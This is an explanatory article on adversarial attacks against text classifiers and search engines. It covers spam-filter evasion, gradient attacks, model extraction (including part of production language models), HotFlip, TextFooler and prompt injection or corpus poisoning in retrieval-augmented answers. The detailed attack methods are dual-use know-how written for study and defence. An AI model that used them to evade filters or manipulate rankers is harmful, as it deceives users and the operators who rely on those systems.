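# Adversarial machine learning: attacks on text classifiers and the lessons for search engines

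## Threat models, attack families and the parts of a search engine

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people deliberately make machine-learning models fail and how to defend against this. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so the two main ways to attack it are to choose the inputs it receives once it is in use and to tamper with the examples it learns from. Spam filters were among the field's first subjects. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first demonstrated attacks on them to 2004, nine years before two research groups found an effective way to mislead neural networks.

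A spammer wants to advertise a diet product to a million strangers. The mail provider runs each incoming message through a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, here spam and legitimate mail. The classifier gives the message a score, say between 0 and 1, for how strongly it resembles the spam in its training data. Suppose the provider sends every message that scores 0.90 or above to the junk folder, and the spammer's first draft scores 0.97. Swapping the most obvious sales words for blander ones lowers the score to 0.93. Adding a paragraph of ordinary office talk lowers it to 0.84, and the message reaches the inbox with its offer intact. The spammer can do this without seeing any scores, by sending drafts to a test account and checking which folder they arrive in.

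The message that got through is a false negative, which is spam that the filter classified as honest. A false positive is an honest message sent to the junk folder, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest inputs that a detector wrongly flags. The provider could catch this message by lowering the threshold to 0.80. But suppose that out of 10,000 honest messages, 10 score at least 0.90 and 60 score at least 0.80. Lowering the threshold would then raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.6%, and the spammer could respond by rewording the message again.

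The spammer carried out an evasion attack, which means changing an input at the time of use so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The reworded message is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose to make a model misjudge it. In research on images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice. In text, even one changed letter is visible, so researchers usually require instead that the alteration preserve the meaning. The spammer's requirement is looser, because the message only has to keep selling the product.

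### Threat models

A claim that a filter resists attack means little without a description of the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model and its training data, and access is what the attacker can change and observe. The budget covers money, time and the number of attempts, as well as how far an input can change before it stops serving its purpose.

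Vassilev and colleagues use a slightly different scheme, sorting attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and by the stage of the model's life at which the attack happens. Their "capabilities" are close to access as defined here. Budget is not a separate category, but when discussing particular attacks they name the number of queries as the main difficulty for an attacker who cannot see inside a model, and report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. Whether that is a small number depends on the target. A thousand queries might go unnoticed on a free online service, while a thousand near-identical emails from one new address would stand out.

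Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input changed slightly. An attacker with black-box access sees only the outputs, which may be full scores or just labels such as "junk". Other attackers fall in between and know, for instance, the model's design but not its weights. Few real attackers have white-box access to a commercial filter, but researchers still test under that assumption because it shows how a system performs in the worst case. They also do so because attackers can sometimes approximate white-box access with a surrogate model, which they train or borrow to stand in for the one they cannot inspect.

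The spammer's goal is to have spam pass as legitimate mail. NIST calls this an integrity violation, meaning that the system produces the output the attacker wants. Another spammer might aim for an availability breakdown, by making the filter send so much legitimate mail to the junk folder that people stop using it. The spammer's knowledge is black-box, apart from whatever is public about spam filters in general. The spammer has access to every word of the message and learns the filter's verdict from test accounts, but doesn't see the score. The budget goes on sending addresses and drafting time, which are both cheap.

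A seller of hiking boots wants the shop's page to rank higher for a particular set of queries and doesn't care whether the engine works well for anyone else. The seller doesn't know the engine's weights but knows a good deal about how it ranks pages, since search companies publish advice for site owners and anyone can study the pages that rank well today. The seller controls everything on the shop's own site, can ask or pay other sites for links, and can check the order of results for any query at any time. Paying the engine is not an option, as Google tells site owners in its guide to how search works that it accepts no money to rank a page higher. The seller differs from the spammer most in budget. Feedback is slow because the engine has to revisit a page before a change can count. An established shop also loses its customers if it drops out of the results, whereas a spammer can replace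 a blocked address in minutes.

There is little evidence on how much effort real attackers put in, but some of it suggests the effort is modest. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which are fake pages that trick people into giving away passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The sample includes only cases where the detector was unsure, so it omits any attack that fooled the detector completely. Still, a threat model limited to sophisticated attackers would have excluded the ones in this sample.

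Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. This rate depends on all four parts of the threat model, so a 90% rate with white-box access is weak evidence of how well an attacker who sees only verdicts would do. Vassilev and colleagues complain that results in the field routinely can't be compared because papers use different assumptions and methods.

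A static evaluation tests a defence on a fixed set of attacks made before the defence existed. An adaptive attack is designed and optimised to defeat a particular defence. It is the more informative test because real attackers can also change their methods, and many published defences that passed static tests later failed adaptive ones.

### Attack families

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number, from generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. For predictive systems Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative systems they keep poisoning and privacy attacks, and add attacks through the prompt and the goal of misuse. In outline, with invented examples from search (the ranker is the model that orders retrieved documents by their estimated relevance to a query):

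| Family | What the attacker touches | When | Example in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to a trained model | At the time of use | A site owner rewords a spam page until the engine's spam classifier accepts it |
| Poisoning | Training data, or the model itself | During training or retraining | A seller pays people to click on the shop's result, and a ranker that learns from clicks comes to favour it |
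| Privacy attacks, including extraction | Queries to the model, whose outputs the attacker collects | After deployment | A consultant submits thousands of queries and trains a copy of the ranker on the orderings that come back |
| Misuse of generative models | Mostly the prompt, sometimes training data or weights | Mostly at the time of use | A user words a question so that the written answer includes material its owner tried to block |

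Evasion leaves the model unchanged, whereas poisoning changes what it learns. The two can overlap in a system that keeps retraining on what it receives, because a single email can be both an evasion attempt and a poisoning attempt. Vassilev and colleagues report several large-scale efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to poison its spam classifier so that later messages would get through.

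Extraction means querying a model in order to build a copy of it or learn its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues class it as a privacy attack, although no person's data leaks, because they follow the machine-learning field in using "privacy" to cover a model's secrets as well as those of the people in its training data. Traditional security taxonomies would use the term "confidentiality". They also note that extraction is often only a step toward another attack. In one of their examples, researchers trained a substitute for the security company Proofpoint's email protection system and used what they learned from it to evade the real one.

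Misuse, which the taxonomy calls "misuse enablement", is a different sort of category from the other three. It names an objective, which is to get around the technical restrictions that an owner has placed on a generative system. An attacker can pursue it by wording a prompt carefully, poisoning training data or retraining the model. The person typing the question is usually the attacker, whereas in search manipulation that person is usually the victim.

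Corpus poisoning means adding or editing documents that a search system retrieves, without changing any model's training. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that a language model reads, in order to redirect what it does. A page of false praise for a pair of boots can be corpus poisoning even if it contains no instructions. Vassilev and colleagues class both as "indirect prompt injection" because both require the attacker to control a resource that the model will read. This grouping suits a taxonomy of attackers' capabilities, but defenders need the distinction because a detector that looks for hidden commands will miss a page that contains only false claims.

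NIST is still revising the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues. According to its web page, a corrected file of 1 April 2025 updated the author affiliations and improved the descriptions of the figures. On 3 June 2025, NIST noted an error on page x that it will correct in a future revision. That page holds most of the index of attacks on predictive systems, so until the revision appears, the chapters are a safer guide to where an attack belongs.

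### From the crawler to the written answer

A search engine does much of its work before anyone types a query. Google describes three stages (crawling, indexing and serving results) and warns that not every page makes it through each one. A finer division is more useful for analyzing attacks, because different people can write the input at different points.

**Crawling.** A crawler is a program that fetches pages. Google's crawler finds new pages by following links from pages it already knows and by reading lists that site owners submit. An algorithm determines which sites it visits, how often, and how many pages it fetches from each. The crawler also runs the code on a page, so the page's author controls both the text in the file and what appears after loading. Almost anyone can supply input at this stage, because publishing a page and getting a link to it from a known site may be enough,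 though Google doesn't guarantee that it will crawl the page.

**Spam classification.** A classifier scores pages or whole sites much as the mail filter scores messages, and an engine can apply it before indexing, at ranking time or at both. Google's three-stage guide doesn't list spam classification as a separate stage, but it includes low quality among the reasons a page may not be indexed or appear in results. An older interactive tour of Google's system, as eWeek described it, included "fighting webspam" alongside crawling, indexing and ranking. The classifier relies on text written by the site owner and links placed by the owners of other sites. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag a million out of a billion honest pages as spam.

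**Indexing.** The engine analyses each page's text, title, images and videos and stores the findings in a large database, the index. At this stage, Google also groups pages with similar content and selects the most representative one, the canonical page, as the version that results may show. Software makes that selection from material the site owners wrote, including parts that most visitors never look at, such as the text descriptions attached to images. Someone who copies another site's article also supplies input to the selection, since the engine must then choose between the copy and the original.

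**First-stage retrieval.** A search engine cannot examine every page closely for each query, so it first uses a fast method to pick out candidates. Only these candidates go on to the ranker, so a page left out at this stage is never ranked, however relevant it is. The older method looks up which pages contain the words of the query. Dense retrieval instead uses a model to turn the query and each page into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and finds the pages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A common measure of closeness is the dot product, *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*d*ₙ, where *q* is the query's vector and *d* is the page's. The searcher writes the query, but the site owner writes the page and so can influence *d*.

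**Ranking.** The ranker puts the candidates in order. Google says it uses hundreds of factors, including the searcher's location, language and device, so a search for bicycle repair shops gives different results in Paris and Hong Kong. The site owner again writes the page's text, while other site owners create the links to it. Searchers may also influence the ranking. According to *Google leak*, a second-hand reconstruction from leaked documents by the search consultancy Resoneo, Google analyses user behaviour both to reorder results and to train its models. If this is right, fake clicks can raise a page's position immediately and also corrupt the data used to train later rankers, which makes them a poisoning attack.

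**The written answer.** Some engines add an optional last stage, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes an answer from documents fetched for the question. The model determines what the answer claims and which pages it draws on. Its input combines standing instructions from the engine's operator, a question from the searcher and pages written by strangers. Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems of language models to data and instructions reaching the model through the same channel. Anyone who wrote one of the fetched pages has in effect written part of the prompt. Some site owners already edit their content so that AI-written answers cite or recommend it more often, a practice known as generative engine optimisation (GEO).

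Much of a search engine's input, from the crawler to the written answer, comes from people who profit from the output. A classifier that inspects factory parts gets its images from a camera, but a boot seller writes the page that the engine ranks and earns more when it ranks higher. Search companies encourage some optimization. Google offers its guide partly to help site owners "optimize how your site appears in Google Search". A clear title or an accurate description helps both the searcher and the shop, while repeating "hiking boots" a hundred times helps only the shop. The engine has to distinguish between these practices largely from text that the seller wrote with the engine in mind.

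## Finding an input that a classifier gets wrong

In an evasion attack, the attacker starts with an input that the model classifies correctly and searches among the changes they can make for one that causes an error. For example, a hypothetical spam filter scores a message by adding up a weight for each word, plus a fixed number called the bias. "Prize" has a weight of +2.1, "claim" +1.4 and "now" +0.3, and the bias is −1.5, so a message made of those three words scores 2.3. The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ), turns a score *s* into a probability, which here is 91% spam. The spammer then adds "meeting" (−0.9), "attached" (−0.8) and "Thursday" (−0.7), which lowers the score by 2.4 to −0.1 and the probability to 47.5%. If the filter blocks everything above 50%, the message gets through.

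Researchers usually describe the search in terms of the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the correct answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. By that measure, the three added words raised the loss from 0.10 to 0.74. The general problem is:

maximise *L*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) over all *δ* in Δ(*x*)

Here *x* is the original input, *y* its correct label, *δ* the change, and Δ(*x*) the set of changes the attacker may make. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, whereas the attacker adjusts the input to raise it, with the weights fixed. In image research, Δ(*x*) is often the set of changes that move no pixel by more than *ε*. For a spammer, it is the set of changes after which the message still sells the product, which is much harder to write as a formula.

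In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues looked for the lowest-cost change that gets a message past a spam filter. The spammer gives up if that cost exceeds the value of getting through. Finding the change is computationally hard in general, but if the spammer can only add words and each has the same cost, the spammer can simply add the most innocent-looking word, then the next, until the message passes. The researchers tried this on a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by comparing how often it appears in spam and in legitimate mail. Before the attack, the filter missed 94 of 481 spam messages. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, it missed 408. A second filter, built to anticipate the added words, missed only 93, but its designers assumed that they knew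 the spammer's costs and strategy exactly.

The spammer in that experiment also knew every weight in the filter. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek tested how well a spammer could do by guessing. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum-entropy filter, which has the same form as the invented filter above, on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because real spammers had already padded so many messages this way. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better. About 112 of them were enough to disguise a typical blocked message from the naive Bayes filter, and 149 from the maximum-entropy filter. Those figures assume that the spammer happened to pick the best source text for each filter. News articles gave the best word list against naive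 Bayes but the worst against maximum entropy, where the spammer would have needed 735 words.

### How small changes add up

A few words can account for most of a short message's score, but a single pixel rarely matters much to an image classifier. An attacker can still succeed by changing many pixels slightly. Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, each with a weight of size 0.05, and the attacker can move each input by at most 0.1. Moving one input by 0.1 shifts the score by only 0.005. Moving every input by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 5. That would take the earlier score of 2.3 to −2.7, and the probability from 91% to about 6%. If the attacker chose the directions at random, most of the shifts would cancel out and the total would typically be around 0.16.

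*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that changing each of a linear classifier's *n* inputs by at most *ε* can move its score by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input changes by more than *ε*.

A neural network has no single list of weights from inputs to output, but its gradient does a similar job near a given input. It shows, for each input, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to define the fast gradient sign method:

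*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*, *y*))

The attacker computes the gradient once, keeps only its plus or minus sign for each input value, and moves every value by *ε* in that direction. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and *ε* = 0.25. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers, though people could still read the digits. The error rate of a logistic regression that told 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

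Vassilev and colleagues credit two groups, led by Biggio and Szegedy, with independently discovering gradient attacks in 2013. Szegedy's group looked for the smallest change that would move an image into a chosen class. Biggio's group studied classifiers that separate malicious from benign inputs, and pushed the score as far toward "benign" as it could. Szegedy's optimisation took a lot of computation. The one-step method, which came a year later, took little enough that adversarial examples could be generated in bulk during training.

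A single step can overshoot or miss a better direction, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)))

Here *α* is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the input to the nearest point in the permitted set. If a pixel started at 0.50 and may move by at most 0.03, the projection moves a step that reaches 0.54 back to 0.53. The formula increases the loss for the correct label, even though the method's name includes "descent". An attacker who wants one particular wrong label instead lowers the loss for that label. Neither formula works directly on text, because a word such as "prize" can't be changed by 0.03, so attacks on text classifiers search over whole words and characters.

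### Why such inputs exist

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that accurate models have so many adversarial examples because neural networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed the problem to extreme non-linearity. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train, so many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. Their main evidence was the success of a one-step attack that treats the network as linear. They also tested a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that gives confident answers only near familiar inputs. It still misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

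*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear account as "currently generally accepted", but a more direct test contradicted its strict form. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the space of inputs into regions and behave exactly linearly within each. If the linear account were strictly true, an image and its adversarial version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they fall in different ones, and that the path in the fast-gradient direction is significantly less linear than a path in a random direction. A looser version of the account could still hold, because a network's output can rise steadily along a path even if its slope changes slightly at many points.

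Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. In their terms, a feature is any function *f* that turns an input into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input. Features that are useful but not robust help on ordinary data but fail under attack. The word "Thursday" in the invented filter is one such feature, because it does indicate honest mail but any spammer can type it.

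Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to some other class, and relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set is full of mistakes, such as a picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new classifier on it and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It scored 63.3% when the new labels were random, against 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original data and about 10% for guessing. This suggests that the alterations contained patterns useful for classifying normal photographs, rather than just meaningless quirks of the first classifier.

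The altered images might still carry traces of robust features that match the new labels. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher, Gabriel Goh, found a small amount of this leakage in the random-label version. Leakage is a harder explanation to support for their second version, in which they gave every image of one class the same wrong label. If dogs were labeled as cats, for example, a classifier that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats. The new classifier still scored 43.7% on normal photographs.

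These results show that predictive features people don't use can produce adversarial examples, but not that they produce all of them. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge this and cite adversarial examples that another researcher built without such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of that kind "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one particular set of weights. Researchers also disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people do recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless patterns in the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as the 2019 experiment implied, arguing that a truly useful feature should also help a model learn good general representations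 of images.

A newer hypothesis is that classifiers are vulnerable because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and changing one disturbs others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that training for robustness changed superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they showed only the second effect, which leaves open whether superposition causes the vulnerability there. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) makes the more limited claim that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

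Linearity helps explain how tiny changes add up. The work on features, which helps explain why a model has harmful directions, matters more for a text filter. A spammer needs only a few words that honest people use and spammers normally don't, and a filter that ignored all such words would be less accurate on ordinary mail.

### Attacks without the weights

An attacker who can't see the target's gradients can build the adversarial example on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. Vassilev and colleagues describe two ways to get a surrogate. The attacker can query the target and train a model on its answers, or train several models without querying the target and look for one change to the input that fools all of them.

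Adversarial examples transfer between models because different models make similar mistakes. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, when a neural network and a simpler linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave it the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Agreement between the neural network and a radial basis function network, which is less linear, was 54.3%. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the similarity to shared non-robust features, and tested this by training five network designs on their "mislabelled" images. Adversarial examples from the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from those images.

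Attacks usually succeed less often when transferred to a model other than the one they were made on. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered digits fooled the network they were made on 89.4% of the time. Digits altered using a similar network that had been trained to resist attack fooled the first network 40.9% of the time. According to Vassilev and colleagues, how well an attack transfers depends mainly on the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the surrogate, the model used to make the attack.

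If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient directly. They raise one input by a small amount *h*, lower it by the same amount, and compare the losses:

gradient for input *i* ≈ [*L*(*x* + *h* at *i*) − *L*(*x* − *h* at *i*)] / 2*h*

This takes two queries per input value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so one full gradient would take 301,056 queries. The attacks that succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries have to use a shortcut, such as changing many values at once in random directions and keeping the directions that help. This can work because the attacker needs only a direction that tends to raise the loss, not an accurate gradient.

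Some classifiers return only a label, and most small changes to an input don't change it. The attacker therefore works at the decision boundary, where the label changes. The Boundary Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first such method for evasion, can start from an input that already has the label the attacker wants and move gradually closer to the input they want to disguise. It takes random steps along the boundary and rejects any that lose the desired label. Later methods estimate the direction of the boundary so that they need fewer queries.

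Lowd and Meek used a spam filter's decision boundary to attack it in 2005. Their simulated spammer starts with one legitimate message and one spam message, and turns the first into the second a word at a time, sending each version to a test account. When the label flips, the spammer has two messages that differ by one word, one barely spam and one barely legitimate. The spammer then adds dictionary words, one at a time, to the barely spam message. Any word that gets it into the inbox is a "good word" that the spammer can reuse in other messages.

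### Copying the model

With enough queries, an attacker can recover the model itself, most easily if it is linear and returns exact scores. The invented filter returns a probability *p*, and log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) gives the score before the logistic function. For an empty message, the filter returns 18.2%, which corresponds to a score of −1.5, the bias. For a message containing only "prize", it returns 64.6%, which corresponds to a score of 0.6, so the weight of "prize" is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1. Five more queries, one for each of the other words, give the remaining weights. In general, a linear model with *d* weights and a bias has *d* + 1 unknowns, and each exact score gives one linear equation, so *d* + 1 well-chosen queries recover the whole model. The attacker must know which features the model uses and be able to submit any combination of them. Rounded scores give only approximate weights.

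In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of equation-solving against commercial services run by BigML and Amazon. They also extracted decision trees and neural networks, which need other methods or more queries, and found that hiding the confidence scores didn't fully prevent extraction.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) proved that labels alone are enough for some linear models. If the features are continuous, the attacker finds a point almost exactly on the boundary and moves it off the boundary by changing one feature by a fixed amount. They then measure how far each of the other features has to move to bring the label back. A feature with twice the weight has to move half as far. This recovers the weights to any chosen precision, up to a common scale, because doubling every weight and the threshold would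 leave all the labels unchanged.

Words are harder because each is either in the message or not, so the attacker can't change it gradually. Lowd and Meek showed that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves this problem efficiently in every case. They also showed that a spammer can find a good disguise without knowing which words can affect the label. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and keeps undoing differences from the ideal sales pitch, or replacing two differences with one, as long as the message still passes the filter. When no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many differences from the pitch as the best possible disguise.

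In tests on the Hotmail filters, the typical disguise needed at most 17% more changes than the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more. The median number of queries ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the word list. These medians exclude the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum-entropy runs in which the simulated spammer never found a starting pair of messages. Evading the filter was therefore much easier than copying it, though it still took thousands of messages.

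Attackers can also extract part of some large language models. The last step in these models multiplies an internal vector by a matrix to produce a score for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries but the vector may have only a thousand or two, so the lists of scores follow a pattern that an attacker can detect with linear algebra after collecting enough of them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this to recover the final matrix of two small OpenAI models, up to a change of coordinates, for less than $20 in queries. They didn't recover the other layers, so they couldn't have run a copy of either model.

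### What labels, scores and ranks are worth

In their good-word experiments, Lowd and Meek directly measured how much a spam filter's labels help an attacker. They counted how many words an attacker would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through, first with no feedback and then with two searches that use labels. The shorter search stops once it has found enough good words, while the longer one looks for the best ones.

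| Spammer's feedback | Naive Bayes filter | Maximum-entropy filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 112 words | 149 words |
| Labels, shorter search | 59 words after 3,083 queries | 20 words after 4,262 queries |
| Labels, longer search | 29 words after 61,982 queries | 9 words after 68,987 queries |

The maximum-entropy filter was the more accurate of the two on ordinary mail, missing 31% less spam, but it was much easier to beat with labels. It had learned some very large weights, so a spammer who found the right words needed few of them. Whether the longer search is worthwhile depends on the scale of the campaign. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 test emails is reasonable to get 10 million past a filter, but that even 10,000 may be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

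A spammer who could see the classifier's scores would have needed fewer queries. Someone who sees only the label "junk" can't tell that a change has lowered the spam probability from 97% to 93%, so a label-only attacker has to find the boundary first. The dictionary in these experiments had 23,000 words, so a spammer who saw exact scores could have measured every word's weight with about 23,000 queries. The longer search needed only about three times as many to find the best words from labels, so withholding scores gave limited protection here.

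A search engine gives site owners a rank, which is less informative than a score in some ways and more informative than a label in others. Suppose the boot seller's page has a hidden score of 6.1 and the page above it has 6.8. An edit that raises the seller's score to 6.7 leaves the rank unchanged, and the seller may wrongly conclude that it did nothing. The rank can also change without any edit if a competitor improves its page or the engine updates its ranker. But a single page of ten results gives 45 comparisons between pairs of pages, and the seller can read the text of all ten. The seller can collect such comparisons for thousands of queries without editing anything, train a surrogate ranker on them, and use it to test changes before publishing them.

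## Attacks on text classifiers

A neural text classifier first replaces each word with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. An attacker can compute which way to move the embedding to raise the classifier's loss, but almost no points in the embedding space correspond to words.

Suppose a small spam classifier uses embeddings of two numbers. "Prize" is at (0.9, 0.2), "award" at (0.8, 0.1), "reward" at (0.7, 0.5) and "gift" at (0.4, 0.3). At "prize", the gradient of the loss is (−1.2, 0.8). A fast gradient sign step with *ε* = 0.1 leads to (0.8, 0.3), which matches no word. The nearest word is still "prize", so an attacker who rounds to the nearest word ends up with the original message.

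A single edit can also change the meaning of a text. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review reverses the review, so a classifier that then changes its label is correct. An attack on text therefore needs a rule for which edits are allowed and a way to search among them.

### HotFlip's estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to choose among swaps that exist instead of taking a step toward a point that may not. If *g* is the gradient at the current embedding, the estimated effect of a swap is:

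change in loss ≈ *g* · (*e*_new − *e*_old)

Replacing "prize" with "gift" changes the embedding by (−0.5, 0.1), so the estimate is (−1.2 × −0.5) + (0.8 × 0.1) = 0.68. The estimate is 0.48 for "reward" and 0.04 for "award", so the attacker picks "gift".

Ebrahimi and colleagues represented each character as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the position of that character and 0 everywhere else. A flip from character *a* to character *b* subtracts 1 at *a* and adds 1 at *b*, so the estimated change in the classifier's loss is the gradient at *b* minus the gradient at *a*. One forward and one backward run of the model are enough to estimate the effect of every possible flip. Testing each flip separately on a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 13,800 runs.

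The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two embeddings. This is reasonable for a tiny step but less so for a swap, which can be a large one. One flip can also change the effect of the next. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each flip. It uses a beam search, which keeps several of the most promising partly altered texts (ten in the main experiment) instead of just one.

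Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier that reads news stories character by character and sorts them into four topics. Changing one letter of "mood" in a story about the centenary of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence. When the attack could alter up to 10% of the characters, the classifier gave wrong answers with at least 90% confidence for more than 90% of the stories. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy fell from 87.49% to 85.71%. The classifier failed because it builds a word's embedding from its letters, so a misspelled word's embedding can be close to those of unrelated words. For example, "lowered" without its first letter ended up closest to "powered".

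Whole words were much harder to swap. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a classifier of film reviews, they required each new word to be close in meaning to the original and the same part of speech, and they did not replace common function words. They found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly. They concluded that such examples posed less of a threat to word-level models.

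### TextFooler, step by step

Word swaps looked far more dangerous two years later, when *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which needs the classifier's confidence scores but not its gradients. One of the paper's test sentences is a hostile film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The scores in the following walk-through are invented, but TextFooler produced the final sentence.

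The attack begins by measuring how much each word matters. It deletes one word at a time and records how far the score for the correct label falls:

importance of word *i* = *F*(whole sentence) − *F*(sentence without word *i*)

If the full review scores 0.95 for "negative" and 0.70 without "contrived", that word's importance is 0.25. The same calculation might give 0.15 for "situations", 0.10 for "totally" and 0.01 for "characters". If deleting a word changes the predicted label, the formula also adds the rise in the new label's score. TextFooler then removes function words such as "the" from the ranking and works through the rest, starting with the most important.

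To replace "contrived", the attack collects up to 50 of the nearest words in a set of embeddings built to place synonyms close together. It discards any with a different part of speech, such as the noun "contrivance". It puts each remaining word into the sentence and uses a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, to turn the old and new sentences into vectors. If the vectors are too far apart, it rejects the word.

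TextFooler submits the surviving versions to the classifier. If any flip the label, it keeps the one of those closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap that lowers the correct label's score the most and goes on to the next word. Here "engineered" might lower the score to 0.72, "circumstances" to 0.58 and "fully" to 0.44, which flips the label. The review now reads "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality."

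The researchers attacked 1,000 texts from each of several datasets. One target was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Researchers commonly adapt BERT into classifiers by training it further on labelled examples.

| Dataset | Average length in words | BERT's accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
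| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

Older designs did even worse. The accuracy of a recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB after the attack changed 5.1% of the words.

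A spammer would struggle to repeat these results against a mail provider. The attack needs the classifier's confidence scores to rank the words, but test accounts show only which folder a message lands in. When Jin and colleagues chose words at random instead of ranking them, BERT's accuracy on the short film reviews was 68.3% instead of 11.5%. Using a surrogate model didn't help much on IMDB either. BERT still correctly classified 87.9% of the reviews altered to fool the recurrent network.

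Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the fake-news classifier label a real article as fake, but much harder to make it label a fake one as real. A publisher of fake news needs the second kind of error, so a success rate that averages the two overstates the threat from such publishers.

### Context, rewriting and triggers

TextFooler takes its synonyms from a fixed list of neighbours, which can include synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. It once changed "One man shows the ransom money" to "One man testify the ransom money". BERT-Attack, published in 2020, instead hides a word and has BERT predict what could fill the gap, so that the suggestions fit the surrounding sentence. *BERT is Robust!* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) describes the attack as considering 48 suggestions per word and replacing up to 40% of a text. But a word can fit the gap and still change the meaning, as when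 "dreadful" replaces "superb" in "The film was superb".

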